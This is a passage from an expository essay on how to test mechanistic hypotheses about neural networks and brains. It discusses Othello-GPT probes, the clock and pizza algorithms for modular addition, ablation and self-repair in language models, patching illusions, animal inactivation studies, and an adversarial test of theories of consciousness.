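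The theory of separate beliefs also predicts that each belief has its own two dimensions, at right angles to those of the other beliefs. During training, the overlap between the five pairs of dimensions fell sharply but not quite to zero.

The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so the correct beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate makes predictions worse. Within a few hundred steps of training, the networks still used about ten dimensions. When more of the tokens were random, the networks later expanded into more dimensions and their predictions improved. The researchers attribute the early use of about ten dimensions to a built-in preference for separate beliefs. Training may also find the strongest patterns first, and the links between the processes are weaker.

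The two arrangements compared differ by more than a hundred dimensions, so the result could easily have counted against the favoured arrangement. The experiment doesn't settle whether the network represents beliefs or only predictions, because in these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities for the next output.

All of these results come from small transformers trained on artificial data. The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs to compare with a network's activations. The full belief would also have far more dimensions than a residual stream, so a language model could store only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues argue that this limit strongly favors keeping beliefs separate in large models, but they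 call the extension to such models only plausible. There are some hints of similar arrangements in large language models, which place the days of the week in a circle, for example. The researchers suggest that their theory might explain why.

### The right hypothesis with the wrong variable

For hidden Markov models, the theory specifies which variable to look for. In most other cases the researcher has to choose one, and a wrong choice can make a correct hypothesis look false or needlessly complicated. This happened in research on Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black or white discs. Players flip any line of their opponent's discs that they enclose between two of their own.

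Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games, without showing it a board. Given the moves so far, it suggested an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers hypothesized that it keeps track of the board, and they trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

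The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20% on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained one. More flexible probes, with one hidden layer, had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found a linear representation after all. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. These probes reached accuracies of up to 99.6%, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes trained to distinguish "black", "white" and "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*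 (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy for "mine" and "yours".

Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which variable it is trained to read. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. If a network stores m and t along two separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not the colour, because a weighted sum of m and t cannot reproduce their product. A more flexible probe can multiply the two, so its success in reading the colour doesn't show that the network itself represents colour.

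The first linear probes tested three claims together: that the network tracks the board, that it uses the colours of the discs, and that it stores them linearly. A failed prediction alone doesn't show which claim is false, so researchers who had stopped there might have blamed the first. Li and colleagues blamed the third. The mistake turned out to be the second, which must have seemed the safest because people describe the board in black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They add that whether a representation is linear can depend on which variable the observer chooses. If a network that calculates gravity stores the square of a distance, it represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself non-linearly.

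Nanda and colleagues also pushed the network's activations along the direction for "mine" or "yours" to change the owner of one disc. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which used their flexible probe, left 0.12 errors. Both descriptions of the board therefore let the researchers control the network about equally well, and the main advantage of the "mine"/"yours" description is that it is simpler.

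Even with the right variable, the hypothesis doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the full board right. Late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves, it may use a shortcut. Other networks also appear to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all seven learned its layout.

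### Two algorithms that use the same circle

With Othello, a poor mapping assumption made a correct hypothesis look wrong. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a successful prediction if two different algorithms both make it. The best-known example is modular addition, in which the count returns to zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1.

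Small networks often learn to place the numbers on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls this a robust regularity across studies of the task. If p is the number at which counting starts again, the network stores a as the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where the whole number k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. A network usually uses several such circles with different values of k.

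In 2023, Neel Nanda and another group of colleagues described a network that seemed to add numbers by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) named this the clock algorithm and described a second one, the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between their two points, which usually lies inside the circle.

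On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, measured clockwise from the top. The clock algorithm adds these to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between 10 and 3, which lies in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. The midpoint between 11 and 2, which have the same sum, lies in the same direction but further out. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the circle like a pizza.

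Finding that a network arranges the numbers in a circle, as the clock algorithm predicts, doesn't change the odds between the two algorithms. Both predict the same distances between the stored numbers, so representational similarity analysis of those numbers wouldn't distinguish them either.

What distinguishes them is how they go on to use the circle. The pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 all lie at the exact centre, although the sums differ. The closer two numbers are to being opposite, the weaker the algorithm's signal. In formulas, the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c are

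clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Only the pizza algorithm's score depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this to define a measure called distance irrelevance, which is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on that difference. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two stored numbers. The responses should be identical for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the stored numbers, and different for the clock algorithm, which multiplies the coordinates of one by those of the other.

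Zhong and colleagues applied both measures to two transformers trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, so that model couldn't use attention to multiply.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed all but one circle from each network. In the network with constant attention, accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. With ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with constant attention, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. These measurements took little more work than finding the circle, but they could have contradicted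 either algorithm.

When the researchers varied the strength of attention, networks appeared to switch from the pizza to the clock algorithm at a certain strength, and some seemed to mix the two. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers stored the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the other arrangements largely unexplained. They tried every input to check that the MLP doubles the angle, but they did not explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later set out to explain that step.

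### Whether there are really two algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each circle similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and a few circles together leave only one. On this account, the clock and the pizza are still separate algorithms at a finer level of detail.

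In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined all the neurons that use the same circle together, at the point just after attention where the two algorithms should first differ. The activity there for all pairs of numbers should form a circle under the clock algorithm and a filled disc under the pizza algorithm. They found a disc in networks with either kind of attention, including the trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were nearly identical in this respect. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

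A supporting theorem assumes that each neuron's input is the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b. If the two waves are always aligned, the neurons together form the disc. If the alignments are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes up four dimensions. Neither case gives the circle of the clock algorithm. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together or passed through attention, produced a torus.

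The new measurements are strong evidence against a pure clock algorithm in these networks. The two kinds of network still differed in gradient symmetricity on average, though not in every case. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, as the clock algorithm requires. Those networks may therefore use mostly the pizza algorithm with a small contribution from the clock. Whether this mixture counts as one algorithm or two depends partly on how detailed the description of an algorithm should be.

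Other researchers have not all adopted the new, unifying account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) both still describe the clock and the pizza as distinct solutions that different networks reach, though the second paper also mentions the unifying account.

These networks did only modular addition, and a language model might do it quite differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This shows that a general mechanism for addition can develop in a much larger model, but either the clock or the pizza algorithm could use the same neurons for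 both tasks.

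## Experiments that change the internals

Activity can match a theory's prediction closely in timing or arrangement even if the rest of the system doesn't use it. Researchers therefore also change the activity directly and see what else changes. Changing the input is not enough, because a new input alters many internal quantities at once. Brain scientists have learned from such experiments that a strong correlation can be misleading, and they later learned that this is also true of the experiments themselves.

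### A signal that follows decisions

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a patch of movement for about a second, then reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. Area MT responds to movement. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), neurons' firing rates rose or fell while the movement lasted, and changed faster when the movement was stronger. A running count of evidence should behave like this, and many researchers thought LIP either kept the count or reflected it.

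For each neuron, the researchers calculated a choice probability, which measures how closely the neuron's firing follows the monkey's choice when the visual motion stays the same. A value of 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

They then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to direction by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect, and did not bias their choices. The drug had worked in LIP, because when the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets in another task, they chose the one on the affected side less often. So LIP seemed to matter far less than MT for making the choices, even though its activity followed them more closely. Katz and colleagues suggest that the signal in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere.

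Finding no effect is harder to interpret than finding one, because other areas might have taken over from LIP. Katz and colleagues saw no sign of this within or across sessions. They also placed both targets on the affected side, so that LIP in the other hemisphere could contribute less, and still found no clear change.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, did find compensation. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in four monkeys, and tracked choices trial by trial. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias had nearly gone by the 500th trial. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The neurons in LIP stayed silent throughout, so other neurons must have compensated.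 Averaging over a whole session could easily have hidden the effect.

Both groups can now accept that LIP influences some choices, but this does not establish that the area accumulates evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias towards one side and no consistent loss of sensitivity. They argue that the theory predicts a bias, because the LIP in the other hemisphere still represents the evidence for both options. But silencing an area that only directed attention or planned eye movements could produce the same bias. In a 2019 study, Yang Zhou and David Freedman had monkeys report the direction of moving dots by looking at a green or a red spot. According to UChicago News, they concluded that LIP helps interpret what the animal sees, perhaps more than it helps plan actions or direct attention.

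### Silencing one region can disable another

A clear effect can also be misleading. In zebra finches, a small brain region called Nif excites HVC, which controls the timing of song. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but they produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds just starting to learn. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

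The first experiment indicates that Nif doesn't store part of the song, though a researcher who had done only the second might have concluded that it does. This assumes that the brain didn't find a replacement for Nif within two days. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes the general problem that when an animal recovers from a lesion, either the lost area was never directly involved or another area has compensated for it.

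To find out what had happened, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. The song recovered by the second day. By the third, HVC activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in recordings over that time. Only 4 of the 11 lesions were large enough to include in the main analysis, but across all the birds, larger lesions disrupted HVC more.

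The researchers also simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. The activity recovered once the simulated neurons had adjusted their own excitability. Birds with lesions also sang more slowly at first and broke off more of their songs. Relearning is unlikely to explain their recovery, because the birds that lost Nif on both sides did not sing between the lesion and the return of their old songs. Otchy and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms.

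The researchers call Nif's role in singing permissive, meaning that HVC cannot work when it suddenly loses Nif's input, even though that input supplies nothing essential to the song. An instructive area would supply information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. They found a similar discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats performed badly when the researchers silenced part of their motor cortex, but a lesion of the same area left the skill intact.

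Hu and colleagues use the finches to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Silencing Nif with muscimol changes the song, which shows that Nif is causally relevant to singing. Its causal role is what it does for the song, and the muscimol experiment alone fits at least two accounts of that role.

### Combining several interventions

If two parts can replace each other, researchers may have to disable both. *Methods matter* describes two structures in the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing one causes only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones. Someone who tested each structure separately might conclude that neither is important.

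In 2016, Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and others published a study of planning in mice that used such a combination to choose between explanations. The mice had to remember for a few seconds which way to move, and meanwhile neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres signalled the coming movement. The researchers used light to switch off these neurons briefly on one side. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), existing models predicted that the activity would resume where it had stopped and then lag behind. Instead, it caught up to the level it would have reached without the interruption.

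Hu and colleagues list three possible accounts of such activity. Each hemisphere might maintain the plan by itself, each might need the other, or the two might hold redundant copies. The table assumes that redundant copies can correct each other, and adds the possibility that a third area restores the plan. For each possibility, it shows whether the activity that the researchers switched off would return to the right level.

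| Account | One side off | Both sides off | Sides disconnected, one off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | no | no | no |
| Each side needs the other | no | no | no |
| Two linked copies | yes | no | no |
| A third area restores the plan | yes | yes | yes |
| Result | yes | no | no |

Only the account with two linked copies matches all three results. The first result had led the researchers to this account, so that result couldn't also test it, but either of the other two could have contradicted it. The disconnection also showed that one hemisphere can hold the plan without the other.

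The account does not fit every mouse. *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from both hemispheres while one was silenced. In some mice, each side kept its plan when the other was off. In others, silencing the left side also erased the plan on the right, and it did not recover. These mice had used their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere, to feel the object that told them where to lick. When the researchers trained other mice with the object on the left, the asymmetry reversed. A single diagram of the average mouse would therefore be wrong about some mice. Training runs of one language model can similarly differ in how many attention heads carry an answer.

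### Language models also compensate

Researchers often ablate, or remove, a component of an artificial network and measure how much worse the network performs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer of a language model is ablated, another layer can partly compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

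*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. If a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5 points. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP after them.

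The monkeys took hundreds of trials to compensate, and the finches took days. A language model compensates within a single run, during which its weights do not change, so it cannot be learning to cope with the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the intact model already has the capacity to compensate. For example, a later component might always subtract half a point for every point that a head adds. If the head adds 2 points, removing it also removes the later component's subtraction of 1, so the score falls by only 1 and the later component appears to have made up for the loss.

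Researchers can look for backups by removing two things at once, as with the two structures for eye movements. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first remove the heads known to matter, then measure how much more harm removing each remaining head does than before. They tested this on GPT-2-small, where other researchers had already documented backup heads for identifying the recipient of an object. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they removed the main heads and also prevented the backups from responding, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The method helped complete circuits in all eight other models they tried.

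### The choice of replacement

To remove an attention head, a researcher has to replace its output with something else, commonly zero, the head's average output or its output on another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats these as different doses of one intervention. If a head contributes 2 points on the prompt being tested, 0.5 on average and −1 on the other prompt, the replacements lower its contribution by 2, 1.5 and 3 points respectively. Two studies that use different replacements can therefore produce different estimates of the same head's importance without either having made a mistake.

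When the replacement comes from another prompt, the choice of prompt also determines which variable the experiment tests. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhang and Nanda that the results of patching (copying activations from one run into another) vary with how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. In the example where Kristi gives something to Juana, the researcher could make Juana the giver, which changes whether the recipient was named first or second. Or the researcher could put two new names in the same places, which keeps the order. Patching a head that passes on only the order would affect the output in the first experiment but not in the second.

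### Waking a dormant pathway

Replacing a whole head or layer inserts activations that the network produced together on some input. But distributed alignment search replaces only the part of a layer's activity that lies along certain directions, which can create combinations that never occur otherwise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how such an intervention could succeed for the wrong reason.

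The network copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Unit h₁ equals the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ would affect the output, but it is always 0. Unit h₃ equals the input and passes it to the output. With suitable weights, the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 3.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
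| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base with h₃ from the source | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's value along h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the researcher replaces the value along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. In the source, h₁ is 2 higher and h₂ is the same, so the intervention raises each unit by 1. Raising h₂, which is normally dormant, changes the output exactly as replacing h₃ would. The researcher would conclude that the network carries its input along h₁ + h₂, even though replacing both units completely has no effect.

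*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model on the task of identifying the recipient. Replacing the value along one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's entire activity increased that preference by 8%.

To check whether a direction is genuine, Makelov and colleagues propose dropping the part of it that cannot affect the output and repeating the intervention. In the tiny network this leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. An effect that survived would have been evidence that the direction was genuine. Another check is whether the remaining part varies much across ordinary inputs.

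Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine had a larger effect than replacing the whole state at the same place, so a mismatch between the two effects is not enough to show that a direction is illusory. Whether an effect is meaningful also depends on the claim it is meant to support. An engineer who only wants to control the tiny network can use h₁ + h₂. But it is false that the network normally passes its input along that direction, and a mapping assumption is a claim of this kind.

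Keeping an intervention small does little to prevent misleading results. In the tiny network, the source differs from the base by 2 in two of the units, while the misleading intervention changes two units by only 1 each. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that the same problem applies to learned directions in general, because the change they introduce can activate a dormant pathway even though it is never larger than the natural difference between the two runs.

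### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

Even a real effect of an intervention may not show what a component does. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that many interventions change several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have the same effect as interventions on quite different features. They cite an earlier study in which a feature controlled a model's refusals in chats but not in text from the web.

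Li, Tan and colleagues use such inconsistency in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, published in May 2026. They take inputs that a model answers correctly and perform interchange interventions on pairs of them, in both directions. Next, they search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs behave as the hypothesis predicts. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group, and look at what the inputs in the group have in common.

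In the simplest example, GPT-2-small had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are statements about whether certain tokens match. The hypothesis that the model stores the final answer at one particular location had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The hypothesis held mainly on inputs for which "A and B" is false. For these inputs the final answer is the same as C, so the location probably stores C.

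If the location carries C, the hypothesis that it carries the final answer should fail when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". A, B and C are each true half of the time, so this should happen in about 19% of pairs and give an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed score. The intermediate score therefore reflected a different variable from the one being tested. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure to recover the remaining steps, and concluded that the model does not use "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers as the algorithm they recovered.

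They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts with ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. According to the hypothesis, the model finds the answer by remembering the position of the relevant statement. This held for the first three statements and the last one but not for those in between. The model still answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so it must do something else for the middle statements, which a single average would have hidden. A classifier that used the model's internal features could pick out new prompts on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%.

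Their third case is less convincing. They looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activity that represents the language spoken in a city, and the part they found had an IIA of only 14.3%. The method also found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, and IIA was around 98% within each group. But swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so activity with no influence at all would pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that this activity does not represent language in general.

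Letting researchers set aside the inputs on which their hypothesis fails is risky. The classifier reduces this risk somewhat, because it has to identify the right inputs before anyone intervenes on them. The method also needs a hypothesis to start from, and so far Li and colleagues have tried it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

### Predicting what changes and what stays the same

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think a component performs, then derive where and when an intervention should have effects, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. These predictions are much more specific than a prediction that performance will get worse, which follows from almost any account of a useful component.

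Suppose a direction in the residual stream of the small transformer that chooses between money now and money later seems to carry V, the present value of the delayed sum. It might instead carry the delay or the final answer. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher copies the value along this direction from a source question into two others. The source question offers $20 today or $30 in 100 days, so V is $15 and the answer is "now". The other two questions both offer $48 in 40 days but differ in the sum offered today.

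| What the direction carries | Base with $20 today | Base with $10 today |
|---|---|---|
| Present value, V | now | later |
| Delay | later | later |
| Final answer | now | now |

If the direction carries V, the network should treat the delayed sum as worth $15 and prefer it to $10 now but not to $20 now. If it carries the delay, the sum becomes $48 in 100 days, which is worth $24, so the network should prefer it to both offers. If it carries the answer, the network should answer "now" both times. Separating the three accounts takes both interventions, because in each one two of the accounts predict the same answer.

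The hypothesis about V also predicts that the amount and the delay will still be readable elsewhere in the network as $48 and 40 days. Replacing V with the value from a different offer that is worth the same should not change the answer.

Because networks can compensate for an intervention, the researcher should also measure the step immediately after V. If the network compares the two amounts by subtracting today's $20 from V, the difference should fall from about $14 to −$5. If the difference falls but the answer remains "later", V was probably where the researcher thought, and a later step compensated for the change. If the difference does not change, the mapping assumption is more likely to be wrong. If the answer switches to "now" while the difference stays the same, the intervention has reached the output by another route, perhaps a dormant one.

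## Predictions fixed in advance and tests between rival theories

A prediction about what an intervention will change is strict only if the researcher commits to it before seeing the results. Afterwards, the researcher can usually find some layer, direction or time window in which the data fit. Suppose a hypothesis is false, but each of five versions of it has a 50% chance of matching the data anyway. A researcher who commits to one version in advance finds false support half the time, but one who can choose among all five afterwards finds it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵, if the five are independent).

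To prevent this, researchers can preregister a study by recording the predictions, the analysis and the results that would count as failure before they examine the data. Preregistration stops them from replacing an embellishment that failed and reporting the replacement as a success, but it doesn't make any embellishment more plausible. One of the most thorough examples concerns theories of consciousness, which their supporters had mostly tested in separate experiments.

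### From broadcasting to brain hubs

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little, which broadcasts the winning information to all of them, including those for memory, language and action. People are conscious of whatever it broadcasts. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies this theory to people who fail to see a gorilla because they are counting a team's passes. Information about the gorilla may lose the competition for access to the workspace.

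In this form the theory refers to no part of the brain. Chatham and Badre suggest that researchers can use the mathematics of networks to test claims about how a whole cognitive system is connected. For example, workspace theory could be loosely extended to say that broadcasting depends on hubs, the brain regions with the most connections, so unconscious people should have abnormal hubs. A 2012 fMRI study by Sophie Achard and colleagues found that the hubs of coma patients were radically reorganised, according to *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*.

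Later studies measured such changes with a hub disruption index. Researchers plot each region's change in connectivity against its normal connectivity and fit a line, whose slope is the index. The slope is negative if the best-connected regions lose the most connectivity and poorly connected ones gain. *Reorganisation of Brain Hubs across Altered States of Consciousness* reports a negative slope for every increase in the dose of the anaesthetic propofol.

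These results fit workspace theory, but they would also fit many other theories. Hubs in conscious people lie mainly towards the back of the brain, which is where a leading rival theory locates consciousness. *Functional hub disruption emphasizes consciousness recovery in severe traumatic brain injury* reports significant hub disruption in a group of 24 patients, 15 of whom were conscious, so abnormal hubs don't always mean a loss of consciousness. Hubs usually move forwards under propofol, but *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* describes two patients whose hubs moved backwards. A prediction that hubs will change in some way would have been correct in both cases.

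### An agreement between rivals

In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues proposed a much more specific version of workspace theory, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Information enters it through ignition, a sudden surge of activity that amplifies itself once it passes a threshold.

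Integrated information theory, whose best-known proponent is Giulio Tononi, starts from the properties of experience instead. According to the theory, an experience is the cause-effect structure of a physical network, meaning the ways the network's parts affect one another as a unified whole. Its supporters expect to find this network mainly in the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain.

The Cogitate Consortium, made up of supporters of both theories and neutral researchers, set out its predictions in a protocol. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind each one. The most distinctive prediction, from the neuronal version of workspace theory, is that there should be a second ignition when a picture disappears. In this theory, ignition only updates the brain's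 model of the scene. While the picture stays the same, the brain can store the model silently, perhaps in temporarily altered connections between neurons, but the model needs another update when the picture disappears. In integrated information theory, the activity is the physical basis of the experience itself, so it must last as long as the experience does.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
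|---|---|---|
| Where can a decoder read what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Best in the posterior cortex, and adding prefrontal activity doesn't help |
| What does activity do while a picture is visible? | Brief bursts in the prefrontal cortex when it appears and when it disappears | Continuous activity in the posterior cortex |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex with areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly | Those same areas with early visual areas, throughout |

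Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields with precise timing, and 34 were people with epilepsy who had electrodes inside their skulls. They all looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, shown in three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two particular targets. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, using a third of the usable fMRI and MEG data to refine the analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

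### What failed

From the electrode recordings, a decoder told faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy in the posterior cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex (chance was 50%). The agreed criteria also required it to identify the pictures' orientation. It did so in the posterior cortex, but in the prefrontal cortex it failed with both the electrodes and fMRI. With MEG it reached 35% there (chance was 33%), and even this may have been a signal from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal activity to the decoder did not improve it, a result both theories allowed.

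In the posterior cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. This was enough for integrated information theory to pass the test, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while the face was still visible. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the two bursts that workspace theory predicted. The method could detect this pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes did respond when the picture appeared.

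The registered measure of synchrony supported neither theory. A second, exploratory measure showed brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects at about the predicted time. It also showed connections between the object areas and early visual areas, but they were too brief to meet the requirement of integrated information theory that they last. The test of connections with early visual areas was weaker because only 12 electrodes were there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

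Ferrante and colleagues consider the absence of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, and the missing second ignition the most serious problem for workspace theory.

Without the protocol, workspace theory could easily have seemed better supported. Someone might have taken the ten electrodes in visual areas as evidence of ignition. A less restricted search also found one prefrontal electrode that responded when pictures appeared and disappeared, but it responded after 0.15 seconds, not the predicted 0.3 to 0.5. The synchrony that favoured workspace theory appeared in a measure nobody had agreed on in advance, so it is weaker evidence than if it had appeared in the registered measure.

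### Whether the failures reach the theories

Ferrante and colleagues distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core from its proposed implementation in the brain. They tested only the implementations because the cores are hard to test directly. They acknowledge that theorists could respond by changing the implementation and keeping the core. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

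The protocol gives defenders of the workspace theory one possible defence. It predicts a second ignition only if the person consciously detects that the picture has gone, and the task never required anyone to notice this. Ferrante and colleagues reply that a picture giving way to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow. Even a defender who drops the prediction of a second ignition therefore has to explain how the workspace updates when what people see changes.

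The missing information about orientation is harder to explain as a detail of timing. People saw which way the faces were turned, so according to the theory the workspace must have broadcast it. Either the prefrontal cortex is not essential to the workspace, or the workspace broadcasts only some of what people experience, such as categories. The first answer keeps the core but gives up much of the embellishment, while the second changes the claim that everything conscious is broadcast. A defender of integrated information theory could similarly argue that the relevant network lies elsewhere or that the electrodes missed it. For both theories, how much the results count against the core depends on how firmly supporters had tied it to those brain areas.

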